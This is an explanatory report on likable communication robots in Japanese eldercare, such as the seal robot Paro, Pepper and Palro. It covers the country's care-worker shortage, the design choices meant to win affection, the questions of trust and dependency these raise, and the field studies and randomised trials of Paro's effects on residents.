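# Endearing care robots in Japanese eldercare and their effects on user trust

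## What are these robots, and where in Japanese eldercare are they used?

Communication robots provide company, conversation or recreation in care settings, rather than lifting people or monitoring them. Japanese care homes, day centres and university laboratories have tried them with older people since the early 2000s. The best known are Paro, a furry robotic seal; Pepper, a child-sized humanoid; and several talking figures small enough to stand on a table. Their makers wanted people to like them. This worries some observers because many of the people who meet the robots are in their eighties or nineties and have dementia. They might trust a likable robot more than it deserves, or come to need it if they are lonely. Someone who mistakes a robot for a living animal has also arguably never agreed to spend time with a robot. Others hope the robots will make residents livelier and staff less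 tired, as Japan is running short of care workers.

### An old country with too few care workers

Japan had about 36.24 million people aged 65 or older in mid-September 2026, a record 29.6 percent of the population, according to government estimates reported in Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). The share passed 10 percent in 1985 and 20 percent in 2005, according to *高齢者のようす*, a summary by the Statistics Bureau (総務省統計局), and is officially projected to reach 34.8 percent in 2040.

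Demand for care depends more on the number of very old people than on the number of pensioners. According to the health ministry's April 2026 briefing on the care sector, *介護分野の最近の動向* (厚生労働省, 2026), 2.8 percent of people aged 65 to 69 are officially certified as needing support or care, compared with 58.2 percent of those aged 85 or older. The ministry expects the population aged 85 or older to grow from about 7.1 million in 2025 to 9.8 million in 2035.

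Japan's care workforce has stopped growing, with about 2.15 million workers in fiscal 2022 (the fiscal year starts in April) and 2.13 million in fiscal 2024. Prefectures estimate that they need 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. In fiscal 2024, care jobs had 4.08 openings per applicant, compared with 1.14 across all occupations. Estimates of need change over time. In 2015 the ministry thought that 2025 would require 2.53 million workers (Brucksch and Schultz, 2018, *Ageing in Japan*). It also forecast that only 2.15 million would be available, which was roughly accurate.

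### Insurance, and the places where care happens

Long-term care insurance pays for most of this care. Parliament enacted it in 1997 and it started in 2000. Before then, municipalities assigned services and families could not choose a provider. Everyone pays premiums from the age of 40. Premiums and taxes each cover half of the benefits, and users pay 10 percent of the price, or 20 to 30 percent if they have a higher income. The municipality is the insurer and certifies each applicant at one of seven levels, based on an estimate of how much help the person needs each day. According to Nguyen and Saito's summary in *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, the lightest level means 25 to 32 minutes of help and the heaviest means more than 110.

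The table shows the main settings. The counts come from the health ministry. The costs include the users' own share and come from a report in the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞, *介護費用が12兆円超 前年比2800億円増、過去最高〈厚労省〉* (2026). All services together cost 12.2 trillion yen in fiscal 2025, and 6.85 million people used the system at least once.

| Setting | What it is | Providers, April 2025 | Cost, fiscal 2025 (trillion yen) |
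|---|---|---|---|
| Day centre | Meals, baths, exercise and recreation; people go home in the evening | 24,526 | 1.36 |
| Nursing home | A permanent residence for people with heavy care needs | 8,540 | 2.19 |
| Health facility | Rehabilitation, often between hospital and home | 4,137 | 1.40 |
| Dementia group home | A small shared household with staff | 14,492 | 0.79 |
| Own home | Helpers visit to wash, feed or clean | 35,497 | 1.28 |

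Another 18,130 small neighbourhood day centres and 2,559 small nursing homes bill the insurance under separate headings. Care houses also appear in the robot studies. These are low-cost housing for older people who manage most things themselves but would struggle to live alone. Their residents tend to be fitter than nursing home residents, so results from one setting do not easily apply to the other.

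Brucksch and Schultz note that most Japanese people over 55 want to stay in their own home until they die, although in 2014 only 12.8 percent of deaths happened at home and 75.2 percent in hospital. The government also favours care at home, partly in the hope of saving money. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares care homes and private homes as settings for robots, without reference to Japan. A care home has staff on site who can reset a device and notice when a resident dislikes it. In a private home, there may be long gaps between visits, and the family has to set up and repair the device. Misplaced trust and dependency are therefore a greater concern in private homes, where they could go unnoticed for longer.

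Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning or language severe enough to disrupt daily life. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. *Preliminary study on the benefits of using the robot PALRO* (Inoue, Yatsu and colleagues, 2022) cites an official estimate that 4.62 million people in Japan, or 15 percent of those aged 65 or older, had dementia in 2012. Researchers often describe its severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short interview scored out of 30. The examiner asks for the date and place, has the person repeat three words and recall them later, and sets tasks such as repeatedly subtracting seven from 100 or copying a drawing. A score of 23 or less usually counts as a sign of probable dementia, and a score below 10 as severe impairment. The test doesn't assess whether a person can tell a machine from an animal, so a score is only a rough guide to how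 someone understands a robot.

### The government's robot programme

Japanese politicians have long hoped that machines would make up for a shortage of care workers. *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (Vogt and König, 2021) reports that in 2006 a senior member of the ruling party told one of the researchers that the country would not need migrant care workers, because robots and information technology would prevent any shortage.

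The formal programme dates from June 2012, when the economy ministry and the health ministry set up a joint committee on robotic care equipment. Nguyen and Saito trace what followed. In 2013 the ministries announced five priority items:

- wearable aids for lifting and moving people
- non-wearable aids for the same job
- walking aids for outdoors
- toileting aids
- monitoring systems for care facilities

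In February 2014, Japan's economy and health ministries added indoor walking aids, home monitoring and bathing aids to their list of care technologies. In October 2017, they extended the list to 13 items in six areas. The economy ministry leads development, while the health ministry passes on what care sites need and arranges prototype trials at those sites.

These priorities follow from the labour problem. About 70 percent of care workers report lower back pain, so there is an obvious case for spending public money on machines that lift residents out of bed. Communication robots were added to the list only in the 2017 revision, as one item in an area they share with monitoring devices. A further revision, in force since April 2025, has 16 items in nine areas and includes support for people with dementia.

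The government announced a "new industrial revolution by robots" at an OECD meeting in May 2014 and adopted a Robot Strategy in 2015, and public funds have since supported more than 100 devices, according to Inoue and colleagues. Care providers can also earn a supplement to their insurance fees if they keep using robots and information technology after first installing them, as the Digital Agency's *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings* explains. The policy is still growing in importance. The health ministry's 2026 white paper describes the labour shortage as especially serious in care and stresses AI and other technology as a remedy, according to the welfare newspaper 福祉新聞's *介護・障害福祉の生産性向上が重要 厚労白書で2040年を展望* (2026).

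However, the insurance does not cover every care robot. Among the devices that Nguyen and Saito's students tried at an exhibition was Chapit, a small talking robot that understands about 500 words. It cost 135,000 yen in 2016, and the insurance did not cover its rental. The insurance also did not cover a lifting machine priced at 998,000 yen, so the exclusion was not limited to communication robots.

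The health ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses, makes decisions and moves. This definition includes Paro but not a chat program on a tablet.

Japanese care homes are not full of such machines, although many people outside Japan believe they are. A survey of 311 care facilities, which Nguyen and Saito summarise, found wearable lifting suits in only 2.7 percent of them. These suits are not communication robots, and adoption differs by type of device. But lifting aids have been on the official list since 2013, so their rarity is strong evidence that the homes were not full of robots. Vogt and König toured four ordinary facilities in early 2019 and found managers introducing robotic devices "only reluctantly". They mostly saw sensors, monitoring equipment and motorised wheelchairs, and Pepper was the only social robot they encountered. Four facilities, reached through introductions,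 are a small sample. Still, their explanation for the misconception is plausible. They attribute it to European and English-language media, which still portray humanoid robots as dominant in Japanese care, while Japanese media have moved on to other devices.

### The robots

Four of the robots in the Japanese studies do not hold conversations. Paro, from the national research institute AIST, looks like a young harp seal and responds to touch and voices with movements and cries. Inoue and colleagues report that about 7,000 Paros were in use in more than 30 countries in 2021. AIBO is a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999, discontinued in 2006 and revived in 2018. LOVOT, from the start-up Groove X, is a warm, knee-high robot on wheels that uses sounds and gestures to get people to hug it. Hiro is a soft, baby-shaped doll without a face. It plays an infant's voice, and the person holding it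 can soothe it.

Three other robots talk by themselves. Pepper, which SoftBank introduced in 2014, is about 120 centimetres tall and has a tablet on its chest. RoBoHoN, from Sharp, is a humanoid of about 20 centimetres that also works as a mobile phone. Palro, from Fujisoft, is a tabletop humanoid that sings, dances, tells stories and runs quizzes. One Palro model for businesses costs 670,000 yen and cannot recognise spoken commands while it is speaking.

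Telenoid is a pale, nearly limbless robot that a person can hold in their arms. It is teleoperated, meaning that a hidden or remote person controls its speech or movement, so someone who confides in Telenoid is confiding in its operator, whether or not they know it.

Care homes mostly use these robots during the recreation hour, which nearly every facility already runs. In the Palro sessions that Inoue and colleagues organised, for example, staff seated up to ten residents in a semicircle around the robot. An occupational therapist introduced Palro, which then led half an hour of small talk, light exercise, a quiz, music, short stories and photographs. The therapist acted as facilitator, encouraging people to answer and stepping in when Palro failed to understand a quiet voice or a strong accent. Because residents were responding to the robot and the therapist together, it is hard to tell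 how much of their response was due to each.

### Liking, trusting and needing

"The residents loved the robot", "the residents trusted it" and "the residents depended on it" are different claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Trust is the willingness to rely on something when being wrong about it would have bad consequences. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person feels close to something when it is present and distressed when it is gone. Dependency is attachment or reliance so strong that losing the thing, or continuing to use it, harms a person's functioning or contact with other people.

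A widow in a mountain village might own a twenty-year-old car that she is fond of but does not trust beyond the valley, so she drives it to the shop and takes the train to the city hospital. She also needs it, because no bus runs and without a car she would see nobody. If her daughter bought her a new one, she would trust it at once and feel nothing for it. She might cry when the scrap dealer towed the old car away, because she was attached to it, but she did not depend on that particular car, since her shopping and visits would go on as before.

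Her trust in the old car was also calibrated, meaning it matched how reliable the car was. It would have been overtrust to set out over the pass in a snowstorm, and undertrust to keep avoiding long trips after a mechanic had fixed everything. To judge whether trust is excessive, a study must therefore measure both how far the person relies on something and how well it performs.

Her trust in the car is performance trust, confidence that it will do its task correctly. Her trust in the mechanic includes relational trust, confidence that he respects her and will not deceive or harm her. People can place both kinds of trust in a talking robot. A man who lets Palro remind him of his appointments shows performance trust, since he risks missing one if the reminder fails. A man who tells it about his quarrel with his son shows relational trust, since the conversation could reach people he did not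 mean to tell. A resident who strokes Paro and smiles risks almost nothing, so the smile is good evidence of liking but not of either kind of trust.

Dependency is harder to spot, because a person can be harmed by keeping a robot as well as by losing it. It is easy to notice a woman crying when researchers take the robot away, but a woman who stops going to the day centre because the robot at home is company enough may look content.

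## How were the robots made likable?

The makers of these robots deliberately designed them to be likable, through their choice of parts and through testing and revision. Paro is the easiest case to follow because Takanori Shibata, the AIST engineer who started the project in 1993, published his reasons for many of its features. He wanted a machine that gave people pleasure and helped them relax, rather than one that did physical work, and he judged it by how people felt about it.

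### Paro's body

Shibata (2016), in *Therapeutic Seal Robot*, lists the parts of the eighth-generation Paro, which is 55 centimetres long. It has twelve touch sensors under the fur and more in the whiskers. Three microphones pick up voices and the direction of sounds, two light sensors register brightness, and a posture sensor detects how someone is holding the robot. Seven motors move the neck, flippers and eyelids. Each eyelid has its own motor because Shibata thought eyelids were important for facial expression.

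Shibata expected people to form their feelings about Paro by touching it. His team made an early touch sensor out of an air bag, which stayed soft while measuring where and how hard a person pressed. A temperature control keeps the body warm. Workers sew on the eyelashes and trim the fur by hand. The cries come from recordings of real harp seal pups, and the charger looks like a baby's dummy. Paro weighs 2.7 kilograms because Shibata wanted people to feel that they were holding a baby or a pet, and he thought the weight would bring back women's memories of raising children.

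The team also tested durability by dropping Paros, subjecting them to 20,000 volts and stroking the fur more than 100,000 times. They gave the robot a single switch so that anyone could use it.

### Paro's behaviour

*Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, by Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004), describes the program that controls an earlier version of Paro. The program has a proactive layer and a reactive layer. The proactive layer consists of a behaviour-planning layer and a behaviour-generation layer.

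The behaviour-planning layer holds several internal states, which are just numbers named after emotions. Touch, sound and light change these numbers, which then decay over time. A state transition network, a map of which state can follow which, uses the numbers and an internal daily rhythm to select a basic pattern, such as a pose or a movement.

The behaviour-generation layer turns that pattern into commands for each motor. It sets the speed and number of repetitions according to how strong the internal states are and how much they are changing. Paro might therefore use the same pattern to raise its head slowly once in the morning and quickly three times after lunch. A small set of movements produces unlimited variations, which Wada and colleagues say make the robot lifelike.

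Together, the proactive and reactive layers produce three types of behaviour:

- **Proactive behaviour** comes from the internal states, without any immediate trigger. Wada and colleagues call it "very primitive" compared with a human being's, and they modelled it on a real seal.
- **Reactive behaviour** is a response to something sudden. If there is a loud noise, Paro turns towards it.
- **Physiological behaviour** follows the daily rhythm, which includes a need for sleep. Paro becomes more active or more drowsy as the day goes on.

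To attract attention, Paro's program also changes the priority of reactive and proactive behaviour as the robot's internal states change. This makes it hard to guess what Paro will do next, which is part of its appeal as an artificial pet. Such unpredictability would normally reduce performance trust, and in a pill dispenser it would be a serious fault.

Paro also learns through a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program gives stroking a positive value and hitting a negative one, and it attaches these values to whatever Paro was doing at the time. Suppose a resident says "Momo", Paro happens to lift its head, and she strokes it. Paro will then lift its head at that sound more often. If she had hit it, it would do so less often. Over time its behaviour drifts towards what its owner likes, and it can learn "Momo" as its name. Shibata wanted this gradual change to inspire affection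 and to counter the novelty effect, in which people respond to something because it is new and get bored as they use it.

The designers made Paro object to rough handling by some people but not others. Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly* describes a Paro that acts angry when someone hits it. But according to AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, the robot shows reluctance with people who have developmental disorders, but no upset movement when a person with dementia hits it, because such a reaction could cause the person a crisis. This is a sensible precaution in a care home, but because Paro stays pleasant however it is treated, its apparent mood is least informative for the residents who may find it hardest to understand what Paro is.

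### Why a seal?

Shibata considered basing robots on familiar animals such as cats and dogs, unfamiliar animals such as seals, and imaginary creatures. His team built a dog, a cat and a seal. People liked the cat less after handling it, and some made "severe comments" because they compared it with real cats they had known (Shibata and Tanie, 2001, *Emergence of Affective Behaviors through Physical Interaction*). They complained about its softness and reactions, according to Shibata's article in BBVA OpenMind, *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro*. People expect a cat to purr and a dog to fetch, but the robots could not always meet such expectations, according to Cosmos' *Pleased to meet you*.

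According to AIST (2004), the robot was modeled on a harp seal because few people have met one, so differences between the robot and the animal would not trouble them. People who handled both the seal and cat robots rated the seal higher. A seal pup is also convenient to copy with seven motors because people don't expect it to jump.

Engineers can close the gap between what people expect of a machine and what it does by improving the machine or by giving it a form that leads people to expect less. The robot's seal form lowers expectations. This is a way of calibrating trust without a warning label, which a person with dementia might not read or remember.

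However, the evidence for this explanation is limited. The cat and the seal were different robots, so people may have preferred the seal for its fur or its build. A better test would compare people who know seals with people who do not. Shibata and his colleagues later asked visitors to exhibitions in seven countries whether they knew about real baby seals. But in their paper on the results, they compared respondents by sex, country and fondness for animals, not by their answer to that question.

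Low expectations also have a drawback. A resident who has never seen a seal pup has little reason to be disappointed by what Paro can do, but she also has little basis for recognizing that it isn't a real seal.

### Cute, blank and helpless

Paro also uses what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz described in 1943 as baby schema, the large eyes, round face, big head and soft body that prompt people to give care. Shibata modeled Paro on a harp seal in its first three weeks or so, when its fur is still white. In Japan, designers can also draw on kawaii, an idea of cuteness that they treat as a property to build into a product. Handwriting and lunch boxes can be kawaii, as well as babies. "Cute" was among Paro's highest scores in all seven countries, so the design worked well beyond Japan.

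Pepper is childlike in a different way. It is about as tall as a seven-year-old, with large round eyes and a high voice, and in Japanese it calls itself *boku*, a pronoun that boys and some men use. A childlike manner could lower expectations as the seal does, because adults forgive a child for misunderstanding them. But Pepper also speaks in complete sentences, so people may reasonably expect it to understand them.

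Telenoid's designers removed features instead of adding cute ones. Kuwamura explains in *Robots for Better Communication* (2017) that its face gives no sign of age or sex, so any operator can speak through it and the listener can imagine the person. Telenoid is about 50 centimetres tall, with soft vinyl skin and six motors for its jaw, neck and arms. The operator wears a headset that transmits head movements to the robot, while software generates its mouth movements from the operator's voice. The listener has to imagine the rest, including any facial expression.

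Kuwamura hypothesizes that people fill these gaps in a flattering way, especially while hugging the robot. People with dementia do something similar when they miss a word and guess it from context. But after comparing Telenoid with a mock-up, Kuwamura concluded that people need at least some response before they can imagine a conversation partner.

Another of Kuwamura's experiments, separate from the fieldwork in care homes, used Hugvie, a cushion that a person hugs while talking to someone at a distance, and which carries only the other person's voice. Participants who hugged it during a first conversation with someone mistakenly felt that a good relationship was forming, and that the other person loved them instead of just liking them. This is quite strong evidence that a physical design can distort a social judgement, because the hug gave them no information about the other person's feelings.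 Feeling loved is different from being willing to rely on someone, so this is not direct evidence of relational trust, though one might lead to the other.

Another strategy, used by Michio Okada of Toyohashi University of Technology, is to build robots that need help. His Sociable Trash Box has a camera and an infrared sensor but cannot pick up litter. It moves around a room until it finds some, then asks people to pick the litter up, according to *The Robot that Won't Help You*. Diversity in the Arts describes how it asks, by tottering towards people and stooping slightly. *Weak robots* (Okada, 2022) also describes robots that forget important words while telling children old stories. Another of his robots fidgets bashfully while trying to hand out chocolate bars.

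The journalist 林 (2012), who interviewed Okada, compares the bin to a baby. A baby's helplessness prompts its mother to care for it, so the baby gets milk and she gets the pleasure of being needed. In the same way, the bin collects litter and the helper gets a small sense of achievement. Hiro, the faceless doll that residents soothe, is a similar example in eldercare.

Okada argues that advanced machines have weaknesses too, and that their makers should expose these moderately instead of hiding them. This helps users judge what a robot can do, since people who have watched his bin hesitate beside a paper cup are unlikely to overestimate it. But a robot that openly shows its limits can still get people to do things by making them feel sorry for it. This appeal to emotion is less innocent than showing the limits, because Okada chose to leave out the arm. He jokes in his slides from Toyohashi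 University of Technology that the bin is "a bit sly".

### Is cuteness a dark pattern?

In 2019 the New Zealand researchers Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots can work as a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests. A familiar example of a dark pattern is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. Lacey and Caudwell argued that a cute robot offers an immediate pleasure that can crowd out thoughts about the long term. It also leads people to respond when they would otherwise stop and decide, and it draws out emotional reactions that the company behind it can record as data.

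They had already raised privacy concerns in *Super cute home robots are coming*, a 2017 essay in The Conversation about robots that used cameras, recognised faces and voices, and connected to the internet. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises a June 2026 newspaper article in which the American law professor Ryan Calo made a similar case. He thinks the basic problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it", and that cuteness makes people more vulnerable to this.

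Lacey and Caudwell's argument is about design and does not show that owners of cute robots give away more information than owners of plain ones. It is also much stronger for robots that hold conversations, recognise faces or send recordings elsewhere than it is for Paro. Paro's specifications list light sensors instead of a camera, and it learns only a name and some preferred behaviour from its owner. It is hard to see what a company would gain from knowing that a resident likes to stroke the robot behind the neck.

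Shibata's writings contain a reply to the charge that Paro uses cuteness to lure people towards something else, although most of them predate it. On his view, enjoying the robot is the treatment. Someone who likes Paro will reach for it, talk to it and perhaps talk to the person in the next chair. He reports that brain-wave tests on people with dementia showed greater benefits in those who liked Paro. If so, a less likable Paro would work less well as a treatment.

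This is a good reply to the claim that cuteness is always manipulative, but it is less convincing as a general defence of cuteness. People who like Paro may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how they respond, so the brain-wave result does not prove that liking Paro causes the benefit. The reply also depends on the resident's interests matching the robot's purpose. They may match, but a care home also gains if a robot keeps residents occupied, and a manufacturer gains if people cannot bear to return one. Whether cuteness is a dark pattern depends on what the engagement leads to, which cannot be judged from the robot's appearance alone.

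### Are Japanese people naturally fond of robots?

Another explanation for the robots' appeal is cultural. Many commentators hold that Japanese people take readily to robots because in Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, objects as well as living things can have spirits, and because Japanese comics and films are full of friendly machines. If that were the main reason, Paro's fur and eyelids would matter less, and results from Japan would be a poor guide to other countries.

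*Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) examines where this story comes from. Šabanović spent four months at AIST in 2005, mostly in Paro's laboratory, and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories. The researchers generally brought up culture without being asked. A professor at Waseda University told her that Japan's "strong animism idea" made it easy to accept that an artificial thing could have a mind.

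She argues that much of this robot culture is an invented tradition, a recent creation presented as ancient. Museums and exhibitions display the mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867) as ancestors of today's robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before people revived them in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japanese technology relied on foreign inventions. In the 1930s, popular images in Japan showed robots as threatening machines arriving from abroad.

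Paro comes with a charming birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register, which gives buyers another reason to think of the robot as a living being. The certificate lists its birthplace as Nanto City, Shibata's home town. When Shibata took Šabanović there in 2012, he compared the workmanship in Paro with the town's traditional crafts. Workers in Nanto assemble the robot by hand, but some of its 200 or so parts come from abroad, and Shibata also developed it in Tsukuba, Massachusetts and Zurich.

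The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson makes a more political criticism in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, reviewed by The Japan Society. She argues that robots depend on state support and so tend to "mirror and embody state and corporate ideologies and priorities". She focuses on the government of Abe Shinzo, which promoted robotics heavily. A researcher told Šabanović that bringing in foreign workers "makes people nervous" and gave this as a reason for the success of robots in Japan. The ruling-party politician who said in 2006 that robots would spare Japan from needing migrant care workers made a similar argument. On this reading, a supposed national fondness for robots helps to make a policy choice look like a fact about the Japanese character.

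Neither criticism shows how Japanese people feel about robots. Šabanović mostly studied roboticists, and the story they tell could still be true even if it is convenient for them. She does cite surveys by Christoph Bartneck and Karl MacDorman that challenge the idea that the Japanese public is uniquely accepting of robots. Paro's results also challenge this idea. Between 2000 and 2006, Shibata's team, which Šabanović had by then joined, collected 1,854 questionnaires from people who had seen or touched the robot at exhibitions. The ratings were high and very similar in Japan, Britain, Sweden, Italy, South Korea, Brunei and the United States.

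Japanese and Korean visitors scored higher on answers about finding Paro cute and wanting to pet, talk to or own it, while Europeans scored higher on answers about how lively, natural and relaxing it was, which the researchers interpreted as a feeling like being with a real animal. The survey is weak evidence of national attitudes in general, because visitors to a robot exhibition are probably keener on robots than most people, and many of these visitors were children. But its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Paro needed a Japanese audience.

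Culture may have more influence on what people do with the robot. Šabanović reports that about 60 percent of the Paros sold in Japan went to private users, while buyers elsewhere were mostly institutions. She suggests that people in different countries relate to such technology differently. Regulation could also explain some of the difference. The United States approved Paro as a medical device in 2009, and Denmark trains and licenses care workers to use it, so institutions there had reasons to buy it that were unrelated to Shinto.

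People may also form expectations of a robot before they meet one. *Staging the Robot* draws on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023 to examine how the state, industry, the media and universities present care robots as already reliable, safe and efficient, often without regard to their intended users. Such publicity especially encourages performance trust, and it can undo the modest expectations that a robot seal or a helpless robot bin would otherwise create.

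## What did the seal robot do for residents?

Shibata judged Paro by how people felt about it, so the field studies he and his colleague Kazuyoshi Wada ran in the 2000s mostly measured mood. Residents tended to feel better after time with the robot, and talked more. But these studies had no control groups, and larger trials abroad later found smaller benefits. In the largest trial, a working Paro held people's attention better than a switched-off one but had no clear advantage in mood or agitation.

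### Five weeks at a day centre

In their 2004 paper on Paro's control program, Wada and colleagues also report a study at a day centre where, by their account, people communicated little and the atmosphere was gloomy. They brought Paro in three days a week for five weeks. The participants were 23 women aged 73 to 93, 15 of whom had no dementia. Up to eight of them sat around a table with Paro in the middle, usually for about 20 minutes.

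The researchers used a face scale to measure the women's mood before and after they played with Paro. The scale has 20 drawings of the same face, numbered from 1 (very happy) to 20 (very sad), and each person picks the face that matches how she feels. It takes seconds and hardly any reading, which suits people who struggle with questionnaires, but it only captures their current mood. The women also rated six feelings, such as "vigorous" and "lonely", from 0 to 4. Urine tests measured two hormone products, one that is high in people who recover well from stress and one that rises under stress.

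The researchers obtained face-scale data from only 12 of the 23 women. The average score before a session varied between about 5.3 and 3.0 from week to week, and the average afterwards stayed at about 3.0. In the sixth week, when Paro had gone, the women were in a slightly worse mood than after their earlier sessions. Eleven women answered the questions about feelings. Their ratings of "vigorous" after a session rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 over the study, and from the second week these were significantly higher than their ratings before a session. The urine tests also suggested that the women were recovering better from stress.

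However, these women were already fairly cheerful. A score of 3 out of 20 is close to the happiest face, and ratings for "tense", "uneasy", "lonely" and "unhappy" averaged 1 or less before the sessions. The study therefore had little chance of showing whether Paro relieves loneliness or anxiety.

The staff described more striking changes. One woman who rarely talked to others began to do so after playing with Paro. Another, who used to want to go home early, stayed to play with it. These stories are believable, but staff are more likely to remember the residents who changed than those who didn't.

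Wada and colleagues also gave six staff members a 21-item burnout questionnaire once a week. A score of 3 or more indicates symptoms of burnout, and none of the six ever scored that high. Their average score was highest in the week before Paro arrived, fell until the second week of the study and then stayed low. The researchers think happier residents needed less from the staff. This could be right, but they had only one week of scores from before Paro arrived, so one hard week at the centre could have produced the same pattern.

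### Five years in a health facility

The team then moved to health facilities, which provide rehabilitation. *Psychological and Social Effects* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues) reports that moods improved again in a three-week study. In August 2003 the team began a much longer study at one such facility. *Psychological and social effects in long-term experiment of robot assisted activity* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004) describes the first three months, when the facility had two Paros. It had three by the one-year report, *Robot Therapy at a Health Service Facility for the Aged* (Wada, Shibata and Tanie, 2006).

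For the one-year report, the researchers used the Geriatric Depression Scale as well as the face scale. The depression scale is a list of yes-or-no questions about how a person has felt over the past week, such as whether their life feels empty. It leaves out physical signs of depression such as poor sleep, because many old people sleep badly without being depressed. It covers a longer period than the face scale, so it is better at detecting lasting change, but people with severe dementia often cannot answer it reliably. The researchers concluded from the two scales that residents' feelings had improved continuously over the year.

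Wada, Shibata and Kawaguchi (2009), in *Long-term robot therapy in a health service facility for the aged*, followed the facility for five years, visiting once or twice a month. Residents were still interacting with the robots, and their moods, as measured by face scales, were still better after time with Paro.

Residents still pick up the seal robot after five years, which is the best Japanese evidence against the novelty effect. Wada and colleagues had worried about this effect because an earlier study in a children's ward found that AIBO, a robot dog, interested people strongly at first but only for a while.

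But many residents probably weren't there for the robots' full five years, since people move on from a rehabilitation facility and some die. A Paro in its fifth year will therefore be new to some residents. Those who got bored with the robot could also stop joining in, leaving the people who liked it to fill in the face scales. To rule out a novelty effect, the researchers would need to follow the same people throughout, including those who lost interest.

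### All day in a care house

In the day centre and the health facilities, the researchers studied people's reactions to Paro mainly through organised activity and regular visits. In *Living With Seal Robots*, Wada and Shibata (2007) tried something closer to living with a pet by keeping two Paros running in a care house for more than nine hours a day from June 2005.

They interviewed the residents and analysed who had contact with whom. Cameras recorded the public areas from 8:30 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the researchers tested the residents' urine for the same two hormone products as at the day centre. After a month, residents were interacting with each other more, and their bodies' reactions to stress had improved. Wada and Shibata (2008), in *Social and physiological influences of living with seal robots*, extended the account to two months.

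The social result is more convincing than the mood scores because it was recorded on camera and didn't depend on what residents chose to tell a researcher. But the study had no comparison care house without a Paro, so the new cameras, the interviewers or a new shared topic of conversation might have brought the residents together for a month.

### What else could explain the results?

The lack of a control group is the most serious weakness in all of these studies. A woman who spends 20 minutes at the day centre playing with Paro alongside seven others, while visiting researchers take an interest in her, might well leave in a better mood even if the researchers had brought something else enjoyable instead. Comparing her mood before and after cannot separate the effect of Paro from that of the occasion.

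The people who evaluated Paro had also built it, and Shibata is now also technical director of Intelligent System, the company that makes the robot. There is no sign of dishonesty in the studies, but developers make many small choices about what to measure and report, and care workers and residents may want to please visitors who obviously hope the robot works.

Wada and colleagues tried to find out which of Paro's functions mattered. As a placebo, they reprogrammed a Paro to repeat only five types of action and to have one simple reaction to stimuli. It had the same fur and face but was much less responsive. They offered it to the women at the day centre two weeks after the main study ended, but because of illness and hospital check-ups, they didn't get enough data to compare the two robots.

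Even with full data, the comparison would have been hard to interpret. The women were given the simpler robot after five weeks with the normal one, so they might have liked it less because they had grown tired of seal robots. A fairer test would give some people the normal robot and others the simpler one from the start.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that there had been no earlier randomised trial of Paro in Japan. It appeared more than two decades after the first field studies. The best checks on the early Japanese results therefore come from abroad.

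### A lonely rest home in Auckland

For *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland, New Zealand, to either Paro sessions or the facility's normal activities. The hour-long sessions took place twice a week for 12 weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, depression and quality of life, and the benefit they reported was a significant drop in loneliness in the Paro group compared with the control group.

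This is stronger evidence than the Japanese studies provide, because residents were randomly assigned to get the robot. But the Paro group also met regularly and had something to talk about, and another weekly social activity might have made them less lonely too.

The facility also had a resident dog. Residents talked to Paro and touched it significantly more than they did the dog, and more of them joined in conversations about it. The two were not quite comparable, because the researchers observed Paro in sessions organised around it and the dog during general activities.

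### Paro with its robotic features switched off

The Australian trial by Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, comes closest to the comparison that the Japanese team had wanted. It involved 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. The researchers assigned whole homes, rather than individual residents, to one of three groups so that people in one group would not come across another group's seal:

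- a working Paro
- a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which amounted to an expensive soft toy
- usual care, with no seal

Residents in the first two groups had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. A research assistant handed it over with the same short introduction each time and then left them to do as they liked. Moyle and colleagues gave no further help so that they could separate the robot's effect from a facilitator's.

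The researchers used video recordings to measure how long each person looked at the seal, talked, showed various emotions or seemed agitated. Care staff also rated each person's agitation over the previous two weeks. The table gives the results over the ten weeks as effect sizes, which express the difference between groups in standard deviations. About 0.2 counts as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | Working Paro compared with switched-off Paro | Working Paro compared with usual care | Switched-off Paro compared with usual care |
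|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking while engaged with it | More (0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

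The robot's movements and sounds gave people something to watch and talk to, but did not clearly make anyone happier or calmer than a still, silent seal did. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short.

In *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People*, Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014) studied residents of a Japanese nursing facility. Inoue and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people prefer Paro to other stuffed animals. This is compatible with the Australian result, because a person can prefer the seal that responds and still be no less agitated afterwards.

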